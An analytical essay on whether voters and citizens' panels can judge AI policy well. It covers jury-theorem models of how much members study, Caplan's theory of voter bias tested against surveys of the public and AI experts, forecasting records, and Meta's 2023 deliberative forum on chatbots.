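Kitahara and Sekiguchi (2005), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem or Rational Ignorance*, showed that Martinelli's result holds for many kinds of evidence beyond his simple model of information, and even when voters choose different amounts of study. But their model assumes that becoming informed is equally hard for every voter.

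An hour of reading about AI teaches a software engineer more than it teaches most people. *Costly information acquisition* (Triossi, 2009) found that when voters differ in skill, large elections can do no better than a coin toss. Suppose the electorate grows a hundredfold, so that the chance of one vote deciding the result falls about tenfold. The share of voters who find study worthwhile also falls about tenfold, and so does the amount that the most skilled voters learn. Average knowledge therefore falls about a hundredfold, while the random noise in the result falls only tenfold, so the noise outweighs the effect of knowledge. If one option looks better than the other before anyone has studied, nobody in a large electorate studies.

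Triossi could restore the good result by assuming that learning still takes little effort both for people who want to learn a little more and for people who are a little less skilled. Restricting the vote to the most skilled people also worked, as did making everybody more skilled, and Triossi preferred to read the result as a case for educating voters. A citizens' panel does something similar on a small scale by making learning easier for people who were not selected for their skill.

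Voters' expectations can do as much damage as the effort of becoming informed. Suppose most people initially favour letting companies decide when to release a model over requiring government approval. Heese proves in *On Political Information and Culture* that, even when the first bit of study takes almost no effort, there are two possible outcomes. In one, people study enough for the better option to win almost every time. In the other, enough people skip studying and back the initial favourite that it almost always wins, whether or not it is better. A voter who expects the favourite to win comfortably has little reason to find out whether it is the better option. If others began to study, they would narrow the favourite's lead in the cases where it is the worse option, which would give each voter more reason to study too. This can happen with as few as 21 voters.

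Heese suggests that this may explain why campaigns to inform voters have had limited effects. A leaflet makes it easier for the reader to learn, but gives the reader no reason to think that others are reading it too. This is only a conjecture, since a leaflet could also fail because it is dull or nobody trusts it. Panels avoid part of the problem, because members can see one another listening to the evidence.

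### Why uninformed voters may do better to abstain

Adding a poorly informed vote can make a decision worse even if that voter is right more often than not. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time votes alongside a novice who is right 55% of the time, and a coin toss settles any disagreement. Together they reach the right answer 72.5% of the time, compared with 90% if the novice abstains.

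The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer called a related problem the "swing voter's curse". When other voters are right more often than wrong, the better option is usually ahead, and one more vote for it changes nothing. A vote for the worse option is more likely to matter, because it can turn a one-vote lead for the better option into a tie. A voter who knows little, and wants what everyone else wants, can therefore help by not voting.

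Non-experts can also improve a group decision by voting. *Aggregating Information by Voting* (McMurray, 2013) models large electorates in which citizens' expertise varies continuously. In simple examples, 50 to 60% of citizens should vote, including some with below-average expertise, however many experts there are. As the electorate grows, casting the deciding vote becomes stronger evidence that one has picked the wrong side. This effect levels off, so people with moderate knowledge still do better to vote than abstain, and together their votes add useful information. Compulsory voting makes the decision worse in this model because it gives the least informed the same weight as everyone else and discards the information in their choice to abstain.

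The result requires people to know how little they know. Self-ratings of AI literacy predict actual knowledge poorly, so the people who should abstain on AI may not be the ones who do. The result also assumes that voters share the same goals. A hospital worker who knows nothing about language models but would be harmed by a cyberattack has an interest that better-informed voters may overlook, and abstaining would hide it.

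### How large a panel should be

Each member of a citizens' panel has more influence than a voter, but members can still leave the reading to one another, and the temptation grows with the size of the panel. If 15 people study enough to each be right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 95% of the time. If 201 people each study less and are right 55% of the time, their majority is right about 92% of the time. The larger group would catch up if its members were right just 56% of the time.

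Adding members can therefore make a decision worse, but the loss may be small. In *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Koriyama and Szentes (2009) studied committees whose members want the same thing and pay for their own information. There is a best size, but any committee above that size does better than one two members below it. If the best size were 15, a panel of 1,000 would still beat a panel of 13. An organiser who does not know the best size should therefore err on the large side, at least before counting the members' fees.

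The voting rule also affects how much people study. Persico (2004) proved in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* that a rule requiring near-unanimity to overturn the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough. For example, suppose a panel of 15 is voting, change is the right choice, and each member is right 60% of the time. Under a unanimity rule, one member's vote matters only if the other 14 all favour change, which happens about once in 1,300 cases. Under majority rule, it matters about 16% of the time. If members are right 95% of the time, the other 14 all favour change in nearly half of cases, so a unanimity rule gives each member good reason to study.

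Members in Persico's model cannot talk before they vote, but members of a citizens' assembly spend much of their time talking. *Putting Your Ballot Where Your Mouth Is* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2002) shows that when members can talk freely, every voting rule short of unanimity for one side or the other makes the same set of outcomes possible. Members can pool what they know, agree on a choice and all vote for it, and no single member can change the result by voting differently. The proof relies on people voting for a choice they may privately think wrong because their own vote will not matter, which Gerardi and Yariv regard as its main weakness. Still, the result suggests that organisers should worry less about whether to require a 51% or 67% majority than about whether members have learned anything before they start talking.

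A sponsor could get panel members to study harder by promising to ignore some of what they report. *Information Acquisition in Committees* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2007) showed that the best rule sometimes does this, because it can make each member's report count for more when members would otherwise rely on one another. The loss from an occasional bad decision is smaller than the gain from better-informed members. A government seems unlikely to adopt such a rule for a panel on AI, because it would have to announce that it might reject what the panel's evidence plainly supported, and then sometimes do so.

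Paying for results looks more practical. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2022), in *Appointed learning for the common good*, designed payments for a small committee chosen at random. The sponsor often cannot tell which answer was right, so it pays every member according to how lopsided the vote was. A member who expects the others to study has reason to study too, because members who all find the right answer will vote the same way and earn the bonus. The committee needs at least three members, since someone voting alone would earn the bonus without studying. A bonus that is too small can leave everyone half-informed. In one example, five members could all learn the answer for certain, or all settle for being right about 74% of the time. A larger bonus for unanimity, or fines for narrow majorities, removes the worse outcome.

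The scheme suits a citizens' assembly poorly because it pays members to agree. Gersbach and colleagues assume that members are anonymous and cannot communicate, but people sitting round a table could agree on an answer in the first five minutes and collect the bonus. It suits online juries better. Gersbach and colleagues discuss Kleros, a blockchain-based arbitration service that already draws anonymous jurors at random and pays those who vote with the majority.

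The same paper offers a way to let everyone vote without asking everyone to study the issue. The committee votes first, the organisers publish the result, and then everyone else votes. Both sets of votes are counted together. If the population is large and shares the committee's goals, the other voters gather no information themselves and follow the committee's choice. This would give a panel's verdict on an AI bill the authority of a general vote, if the public trusted the panel.

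Several results favour very small groups. In *Do we need a (large) committee?* (2025), Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada find that a small committee, often a single person, is best for a large population if organisers can verify the cost of study and share it among everyone. Larger committees can be best when learning a little is cheap but learning thoroughly is very expensive, which may well be true of technical questions about AI. When an expert tries to persuade the committee, as happens at every citizens' assembly, having more than five members never helps, according to *Optimal size of majoritarian committees under persuasion*.

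These models measure only how often a group gets a yes-or-no question right, and they mostly assume that its members want the same thing. If five people are drawn by lot, there is a 59% chance that none of them belongs to a given group that makes up a tenth of the population. With 150 people, the chance is close to zero. An organiser who needs to know whether a safeguard works could reasonably ask a few people to study it closely, but deciding who should bear the risk if it fails requires a panel large enough to include the people who would bear it.

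## Systematic bias in public opinion, and whether views on AI show it

Averaging removes errors that point in different directions, but asking more people about AI will not remove an error that most of them share. Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006) that rational irrationality makes such errors common in politics, because voters can indulge comfortable false beliefs with almost no consequences for themselves.

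### Comfortable beliefs and their price

Caplan treats a comfortable false belief as a good whose price is what the believer loses by acting on it. The quantity is how far the belief departs from what the same person would conclude after weighing the evidence fairly. As with other goods, people want less of it when the price is higher. A restaurant owner may enjoy believing that foreigners make bad cooks, but the belief costs money whenever the owner turns away a good foreign cook. In the voting booth, the same belief costs almost nothing. If a ban on foreign workers would cost each citizen $1,000, and one vote has a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the matter, the expected cost of voting for the ban is about 0.002 cents to the voter, even though everyone loses $1,000 if most people vote that way.

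Ignorance alone would do less damage than beliefs people hold because they enjoy them. People who know they haven't studied a question have no reason to feel sure of the answer, and should accept a correct one if someone offers it. But people who enjoy a belief may be certain of it without having checked, and may reject the correction too. A leaflet makes learning easier, but it doesn't penalise a false belief as a bet does. Someone who insists that AI will abolish half of all office jobs within two years may become more cautious when a friend offers to bet $1,000 on it. Elections don't penalise voters for their false beliefs in this way, and Caplan argues in *The Logic of Collective Belief* that they favour politicians who sincerely share the voters' mistakes.

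*Myth of the Rational Academic* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who could not see what in this theory stops voters from being far more irrational than they are. Many people believe in astrology, but few want their leaders to use it. One possible answer is that people want only a limited amount of anything, even when it is free, though this leaves open which beliefs they will want. A preference for comfortable beliefs could bias views on AI in either direction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that people push away talk of extinction because they dislike reminders of death. Other people may enjoy blaming rich technology companies for whatever goes wrong.

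### Caplan's four biases and the survey behind them

*The Myth of the Rational Voter* describes four errors in public opinion about the economy. People underestimate how well markets turn private greed into public benefit (anti-market bias) and how much they gain from dealing with foreigners (anti-foreign bias). They judge prosperity by the number of jobs rather than by how much the economy produces (make-work bias). They are too quick to think that economic conditions are bad and getting worse (pessimistic bias).

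Caplan's evidence came from a 1996 survey by the Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University, which asked about 1,500 randomly chosen Americans and 250 PhD economists the same questions. One group of questions listed possible reasons why the economy was not doing better, such as technology displacing workers, and asked whether each was a major reason, a minor reason or not a reason. The public gave most of these reasons more weight than the economists did.

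Economists earn more than most people and have safer jobs, so they may simply have been describing an economy that treated them well. To allow for this, Caplan estimated what an "enlightened public" would believe. The method fits an equation of this form to everyone's answers:

belief = a + b × (economics doctorate) + c × (income, job security, party, ideology and other traits)

Here b is the difference in belief between economists and other people who are alike in all the measured traits. Caplan kept the public's actual incomes, politics and other traits, and added b to estimate what ordinary Americans would believe if they all had doctorates in economics. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (no reason) to 2 (major reason), the public gives technology a score of 1.3 and economists give it 0.3. If income and politics account for 0.2 of that gap, the enlightened public would give it 0.5, which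 is 1.3 minus the remaining 0.8.

Most of the gap remained after the adjustment, and Caplan concluded that the public was wrong about economics. Right-wing ideology was also unlikely to explain the gap, since the typical economist in the survey was a moderate Democrat.

However, the adjustment can only remove differences that the survey measured. Students who already like markets may be more likely to choose economics, and colleagues may reward them for agreeing with the profession. Both effects would be included in b and mistaken for effects of knowledge. Some questions also mixed facts with values. Whether business profits are "too high", for example, depends partly on what one thinks shareholders deserve. Caplan accepts that critics could defend the public by arguing that the experts are wrong, but he considers this risky because they would then have to defend protectionism and price controls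 on their merits. That is a fair challenge on trade, where economists of the left and right have long agreed. It applies to AI only if AI experts agree with one another in a similar way.

### The gap between AI experts and the public

Pew Research Center ran a similar comparison for AI in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Between August and October 2024, it asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. It found the experts through lists of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and the results represent only the experts who replied.

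| Answer | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 64% | 39% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
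| Worried more about too little regulation than too much | About 60% | 56% |

Make-work bias would lead the public to expect more job losses than experts do. *Are The Big Four Econ Errors Biases?* quotes Caplan as saying that in the long run "blaming technology for unemployment is just silly". The public did expect more losses than experts overall. By 2026, nearly eight in ten Americans thought AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. But experts were almost twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers. The public's answer about truck drivers seems to reflect unfamiliarity with self-driving vehicles more than a tendency to blame technology.

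The gap over jobs nearly disappears when people have to give numbers. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to 401 ordinary Americans, 69 economists, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, between October 2025 and February 2026. In the full paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report that the median member of every group expected only a small fall by 2030 in the share of people working or looking for work, in line with demographic trends. The median forecast for economic growth was 2.5% a year in every group. People may still expect large job losses after 2030, since Pew asked about the next 20 years. But if the public had a strong make-work bias, its forecast should have been gloomier than the economists' forecast.

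The groups differed more over policy. Experts favoured targeted help such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income. This difference need not mean the public is mistaken, since people can share a forecast and still want more insurance against it. The long-run view of technology and jobs also may not apply to AI. When machines replaced farm workers, people found other work, but a sufficiently capable AI might do that work too. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive.

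The evidence for anti-market bias is also mixed. Only 27% of Americans told Gallup in 2026 that they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. But in Pew's survey the experts worried about weak regulation almost as much as the public did, and 62% of the public also doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Working for a company may make people too trusting of companies or better informed about them, and the survey data are not enough to tell which.

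Anti-foreign bias might lead Americans to see AI as a contest that China must lose. In September 2026 the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 adults what the government's priorities should be. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. This is weak evidence against the bias, because the poll did not ask whether Americans gain or lose from trading AI products with foreigners.

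Pessimism fits the American data best. The public was far more pessimistic than the experts about AI's effect on the country, although both groups were pessimistic about its effect on news and elections. Pessimism is less common elsewhere. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, although *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) noted high levels of worry in Western countries. If people everywhere had a fixed tendency to expect the worst, it should have shown up in more than three of the 37.

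A fixed tendency would not explain the timing in America either. The share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026). OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so many people were probably reacting to AI they could now see and use. Worry has not faded as people have got used to AI. Gallup (2026) found that familiarity and negative views had both risen in every age group, and 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. But people can become more familiar with AI without knowing more about it, and some of them may simply have heard more bad news.

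Party loyalty may also play a part. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast. President Trump, a Republican, had argued against slowing down. Rational irrationality would predict such a gap, because a voter loses nothing by adopting a party's opinion. Even so, most Republicans disagreed with the president.

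Pew's data allow a rough version of one step in Caplan's method, adjusting the experts' answers for gender. Among the AI experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. The overall figure of 56% implies that about three quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, still nearly three times the public's 17%. A full adjustment would also need the experts' incomes and politics, but even that would not account for who becomes an AI expert, since people who expect great things from AI have more reason to make a career of it. Most of the experts also expected to benefit personally, and they may well be right about that but too hopeful about what AI will do for other workers, such as cashiers.

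### How far the answers move with the wording

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five American surveys from 2026, all based on random samples. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in every survey, but by very different margins. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. In Quinnipiac University's survey, 55% said AI would do more harm than good and 34% said it would do more good than harm. The share of Americans with a positive view can therefore be 9% or 34%, depending largely on whether the pollster offers a middle answer. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, a majority called AI's impact mixed when that answer was available.

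Opinion on the pace of AI is steadier. AP-NORC found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February poll that also offered a "not sure" option. In that poll, 63% said too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly and 16% not sure. The "not sure" option seems to have drawn people mainly from "about right" and "too slow", though the polls were seven months apart. YouGov (2026) found a somewhat larger majority in May, with 71% saying too fast.

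The figures on extinction depend much more on how one reads the question. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Of those who answered, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that 73% believe there is such a risk. But a person can be somewhat concerned about a one in a thousand chance or a one in three chance, so the answers don't show how likely people think the threat is. They also don't show how much the risk matters to people compared with everything else. When Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. In a separate test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children motivated people to act the most, and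 messages about extinction the least. The researchers work for or with groups that want to mobilise the public, so they had a reason to look for effective messages, but no obvious reason to want extinction to come last.

Many people also have no settled view on AI. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that around a fifth of people answer "not sure" to some questions about AI when given that option. When Pew asked whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, a third were not sure. The surveys are good evidence that Americans lean towards worry, but weak evidence of how strongly they feel or what they would give up to reduce the risk.

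### Forecasts as a test with a known answer

Forecasts are a cleaner test of bias than opinions because they can eventually be checked against events. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

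Some of the errors were large. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate, as most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

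Americans on the whole underestimated how fast AI would improve, which counts against the idea that they worry about it because they overestimate its abilities. Experts erred in the same direction, and this weakens the case for measuring public error against expert opinion. In early 2025, a comparison with the median expert forecast would have shown only part of the public's bias.

The test is much weaker evidence of judgement on safety. Someone could foresee how quickly AI would learn to find software flaws without knowing whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop criminals from using that ability. Faster progress could bring new medicines sooner as well as new dangers, so correcting the public's underestimate might make people more hopeful or more afraid. Company leaders know about their unreleased models, which helps them predict the next one, but they also profit from releasing it.

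The forecasts are also not independent tests, because benchmark scores and company revenue all depend on how fast AI improves. A forecaster who expected slow progress would have missed most of them together. Todd attributes some of the misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether a recent acceleration would last. If progress had slowed, the cautious forecasters would have looked right. Wording can also cause errors in forecasting surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, needed a correction after readers noticed that the institute had misreported the answers to a question about how other people would judge AI progress.

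### Mistakes about risk and unwillingness to bear it

A security team and a hospital could accept the same test results for GPT-6 Astra and still disagree about releasing it, and a simple inequality explains why. Let p be the chance that the model causes a disaster, L what a person would lose in one, and G what the same person gains if the company goes ahead. A self-interested person will oppose the release if

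p × L > G

Suppose a software engineer and a cashier both believe that a new model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing them, and each values their own life at $10 million. Each faces an expected loss of $100. If the model would raise the engineer's pay by $5,000 and save the cashier $50 on services, the engineer should support the release and the cashier should oppose it. Teaching the cashier more about AI would not change this unless it changed their estimate of the risk or the gain.

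Differences of this kind seem to be common, since 76% of the experts Pew surveyed but only 24% of the public expected to benefit personally from AI. When people say that AI is developing too fast, they combine a belief about its speed with a judgement about whether that speed is worth the danger. An expert can correct the belief, but the judgement also depends on who benefits, who is harmed and how much weight one gives to other people, and AI researchers have no special authority on those points.

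Some fears, however, rest on factual mistakes rather than taste. Someone might oppose a model because they think a human secretly writes its answers, or because they think a company can delete every dangerous fact from it. A poll that measures only whether people are concerned groups these people with the cashier. To find real bias, a pollster would have to ask for probabilities as well as feelings, and then for what people would accept in exchange for a given risk.

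### Why no group of experts is a neutral yardstick

Even with separate questions, someone would have to decide which probabilities were correct, and experts disagree too much about catastrophic risk to settle that. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) describes a tournament in which 32 AI experts, 48 experts on other existential risks and 89 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among the AI experts, 2% among the other experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median was 2%.

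These members of the public were slightly too relaxed if the AI experts are the benchmark, and about five times too worried if the superforecasters are. Mandel contrasts this with nuclear power, where the public has tended to see much more danger than experts do. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves more than either of the other groups of forecasters. The estimates are old, and college graduates don't represent the whole public, but the apparent bias would still depend on the choice of benchmark if the groups differed this much in newer estimates.

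The choice of AI experts matters just as much. In Pew's survey of conference authors and presenters, those who were more excited than concerned outnumbered the more concerned by about three to one. Mandel cites another survey, in which Pew and Elon University asked 305 technology innovators, researchers, business leaders and others about the changes they expected by 2035, and the more concerned outnumbered the more excited by two to one. The surveys differed in both their questions and their respondents. A tournament about human extinction may also attract experts who already take the possibility seriously, since people who think it absurd have little reason to spend weeks forecasting it.

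Averaging the risk estimates of experts who disagree would not produce a neutral yardstick. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) see no easy middle ground between their own view, that AI will spread through society much as earlier technologies did, and the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI progress accelerates very rapidly. The two views assume different things about how AI gains power in the world, so an average of their risk estimates may match a future that neither side thinks likely. Caplan could estimate what an enlightened public would think about trade by setting the variable for an economics doctorate to one in his statistical model. The same calculation for extinction risk would give the average opinion of whichever experts the researcher had invited.

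A record of accurate forecasts might one day help people choose between competing estimates of extinction risk. Superforecasters gave the lowest estimates of that risk and some of the slowest forecasts of AI progress. Those who thought the risk was low because they expected slow progress now have a reason to raise their estimates. But superforecasters may have had other reasons for their low estimates, such as confidence that people would notice the danger in time. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term existential risks, and it expects to learn more as its questions for 2030 resolve.

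## What happens when random samples of citizens deliberate about AI

Caplan used a statistical model to estimate what an informed public would think. James Fishkin, the political scientist who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, tries to find out with deliberative polls, which survey a sample of the public before and after informing it. The second survey shows what an informed public would think only if the participants resemble the wider public, they learned something, and any changes in their views came from the deliberation rather than the news.

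### Meta's forum of October 2023

On 28 and 29 October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met online to discuss how AI chatbots should treat their users. This was the first of Meta's two forums on generative AI. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes it from recruitment to the final survey. Meta chose the four countries, and each held a separate deliberative poll in its own language.

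The polling firm YouGov recruited participants from its online panels, whose members have signed up to answer surveys, so they were not a random sample of the population. YouGov gave the first survey to 16,344 adults and asked whether they would like to join a series of online discussions. About a third said yes. The organisers assigned most of these volunteers to the discussions and the rest to a control group, which would answer both surveys without a briefing or discussion.

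| Stage | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the first survey | 4,003 | 4,272 | 3,987 | 4,082 | 16,344 |
| Wanted to take part | 1,533 | 1,296 | 1,290 | 1,357 | 5,476 |
| Received an invitation | 1,061 | 1,005 | 940 | 968 | 3,974 |
| Took part | 336 | 402 | 414 | 393 | 1,545 |
| Joined the control group | 472 | 291 | 350 | 389 | 1,502 |
| Controls who finished the second survey | 362 | 236 | 272 | 238 | 1,108 |

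Participants could read or watch a briefing, vetted by an advisory committee, that set out arguments for and against 38 proposals. Over the weekend they alternated between small video discussions and plenary sessions, where experts answered questions the groups had agreed on. Software moderated the small groups by managing the speaking queue, prompting people who had not spoken and stepping in when someone was uncivil. Groups on this platform typically have 5 to 12 members, according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), which analyses three deliberative polls held there. Afterwards, the participants and the controls answered the second survey.

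### How self-selection changes the sample

Chang and colleagues call the participants "highly representative" and say the results generalise to each country's population. They rely on weighting, which counts some people's answers more heavily so that the sample matches the country on traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting cannot correct for traits that the pollster leaves out, such as interest in AI, free time or confidence talking to strangers.

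Participants had selected themselves three times: by joining YouGov's panel, by volunteering to discuss AI, and by turning up, which only 39% of those invited did. Small differences at each stage can compound. Suppose half of a country's adults are enthusiastic about AI, and enthusiasts are 20% more likely than others to pass each stage. Enthusiasts would then make up 63% of the participants. Weighting by age, sex and education would barely change this if enthusiasm were equally common in every group.

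The American participants seem to have been unusually familiar with AI. Before the event, 59.5% had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, while Pew Research Center found in February 2024 that only 23% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. Other chatbots are unlikely to account for a gap that large. Among the American participants, chatbot users were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely than non-users to support letting people use chatbots however they liked, including for romance. If the true difference in support is 25 points, a sample with 60% users instead of 25% would overstate public support by about nine points.

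The last stage, attendance, may have caused a further problem in Germany. Before the event, the German participants and controls gave significantly different answers on 13 of 36 proposals, when chance would produce about two. For example, participants averaged 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 10 when asked whether informed users should be free to have romantic relationships with chatbots, while controls averaged 4.8. Both groups had volunteered, so the difference probably comes from who stayed to the end. Only 40% of the invited Germans attended the weekend event, while 81% of the German controls completed the second survey, which took much less time. In the other three countries, the groups differed significantly on one to three proposals, about as many as chance would produce.

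The organisers could have reduced this problem by also sending the second survey to the 2,429 invited people who did not attend, then comparing everyone they invited with everyone they assigned to the control group. Self-selection most weakens claims about what share of a whole country would support a proposal. The forum gives better evidence of whether deliberation changes the views of people willing to attend, especially outside Germany.

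### What participants learned in a weekend

The organisers asked participants five factual questions before and after the event. The table gives the percentage who answered each correctly.

| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways of using a chatbot | 40 → 45 | 40 → 45 | 60 → 63 | 69 → 76 |
| Challenges of using one | 23 → 26 | 31 → 43 | 33 → 47 | 51 → 63 |
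| How chatbots work | 38 → 37 | 44 → 49 | 41 → 47 | 30 → 37 |
| What it means when a chatbot "hallucinates" | 25 → 33 | 40 → 60 | 29 → 46 | 34 → 50 |
| What data language models train on | 23 → 27 | 28 → 41 | 13 → 21 | 20 → 24 |

Average scores rose by about 11 points in Germany, between nine and ten in Spain and the United States, and four in Brazil. In every country, people learned most about hallucinations, false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. They learned less about how chatbots work, and more than 60% of the Americans still could not pick the correct description after a weekend of briefings and expert answers.

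On questions with a single right answer, the gains were larger where fewer people answered "don't know" the second time. Chang and colleagues infer that participants were filling gaps in their knowledge rather than giving up false beliefs.

The scores are for participants only, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the event. Some participants may have looked up the answers after the first survey or read about chatbots in the news. Those explanations seem too weak to explain a 20-point rise among Germans on the meaning of "hallucination", but they could explain many of the smaller gains.

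### Which opinions the forum changed

For opinions, Chang and colleagues do compare participants with controls:

effect of the forum = (change among participants) − (change among controls)

One proposal would let chatbots use people's past conversations to improve the service without telling the users. American participants' average support for it fell from 5.11 to 4.15 on the 0 to 10 scale, and the share opposed rose from 36% to 52%. But support also fell among the controls, who did not attend the forum. Comparing the two groups to estimate the effect of attending assumes that their opinions would have changed by the same amount without the forum.

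| Country | Change among participants | Change among controls | Effect of the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 (could be chance) |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

More than a third of the American change and about half of the German change might therefore have happened without the forum. Events in the news may have influenced everyone, or the first survey may have prompted people in the control group to think about their privacy. Without a control group, researchers would have attributed the whole change to the forum.

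The comparison covered 36 proposals in each of four countries, or 144 cases. The effect was statistically significant at the 5% level in 30 of them, while chance alone would produce about seven. Spain had 11 significant effects, Germany eight, Brazil seven and the United States four, while chance would produce about two in each country. On most proposals, the organisers could not detect any effect of the forum on average opinion. Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions are informative too, because participants kept them after hearing the other side. But some participants may have kept their opinions because they paid little attention.

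The clearest effects concern consent. Participants in Brazil, Spain and the United States became more willing to let a chatbot use their past conversations if it told them and let them delete the record, and less willing if it didn't tell them. These are mostly value judgements, which people can reasonably make without knowing much about the technology. Germany's largest effect is less convincing. Support for chatbots that rely mainly on sources from the user's own country rose by one point relative to the control group, but more than half of that difference came from a fall in the control group's support, which had started out higher than the participants'.

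Participants also became more positive about AI in general. The share of American participants who thought it had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, and the increases in the other three countries were similar or larger. The discussion may not have been the only cause, since the share of American participants who had used a chatbot rose from about 60% to 71% between the surveys. Some evidently tried one because of the event and may have enjoyed it. Yet the share of American participants who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data also rose, from 57% to 69%.

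### Later panels and what they measured

Other panels have discussed wearable devices, automated decisions and AI policy in general. Few measured both what participants learned and how much their opinions changed.

| Panel | Participants | Comparison | What the organisers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in public services, Norway, 2022 | 118 | 89 controls | Opinions and self-rated knowledge |
| Future of AI in the EU, Belgium, 2024 | 60 | No control group reported | Attitudes before and after |
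| Colorado's AI law, United States, October 2025 | 202 nationally, 52 in Colorado | 273 and 67 controls | Opinions on the law's proposals |
| AI wearables, United States, November 2025 | 319 | Controls, but no published comparison of changes | Tested knowledge and opinions |
| AI agents, United States and India, November 2025 | 503 | None mentioned in the published summaries | Preferences about how agents should behave |
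| AI in general, French-speaking Switzerland, November 2025 | 40 | A survey of 734 residents beforehand | Written proposals |

The best evidence that deliberation changed opinions comes from Norway. The forum on wearables provides more evidence about learning, but without a comparison of changes, we cannot tell how much the event contributed.

### Definitions are easier to learn than mechanisms

Two years after the chatbot forum, Meta and Stanford held a forum on AI wearables, mainly glasses that can record and interpret what the wearer sees, and again tested what participants knew. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that the share who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI rose from 51% to 79%, and the share who knew what a hallucination was rose from 38% to 55%. But the share who knew how AI models learn rose only from 40% to 47%, and the share who knew what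 data language models use went from 12% to 13%, a difference that could easily be chance.

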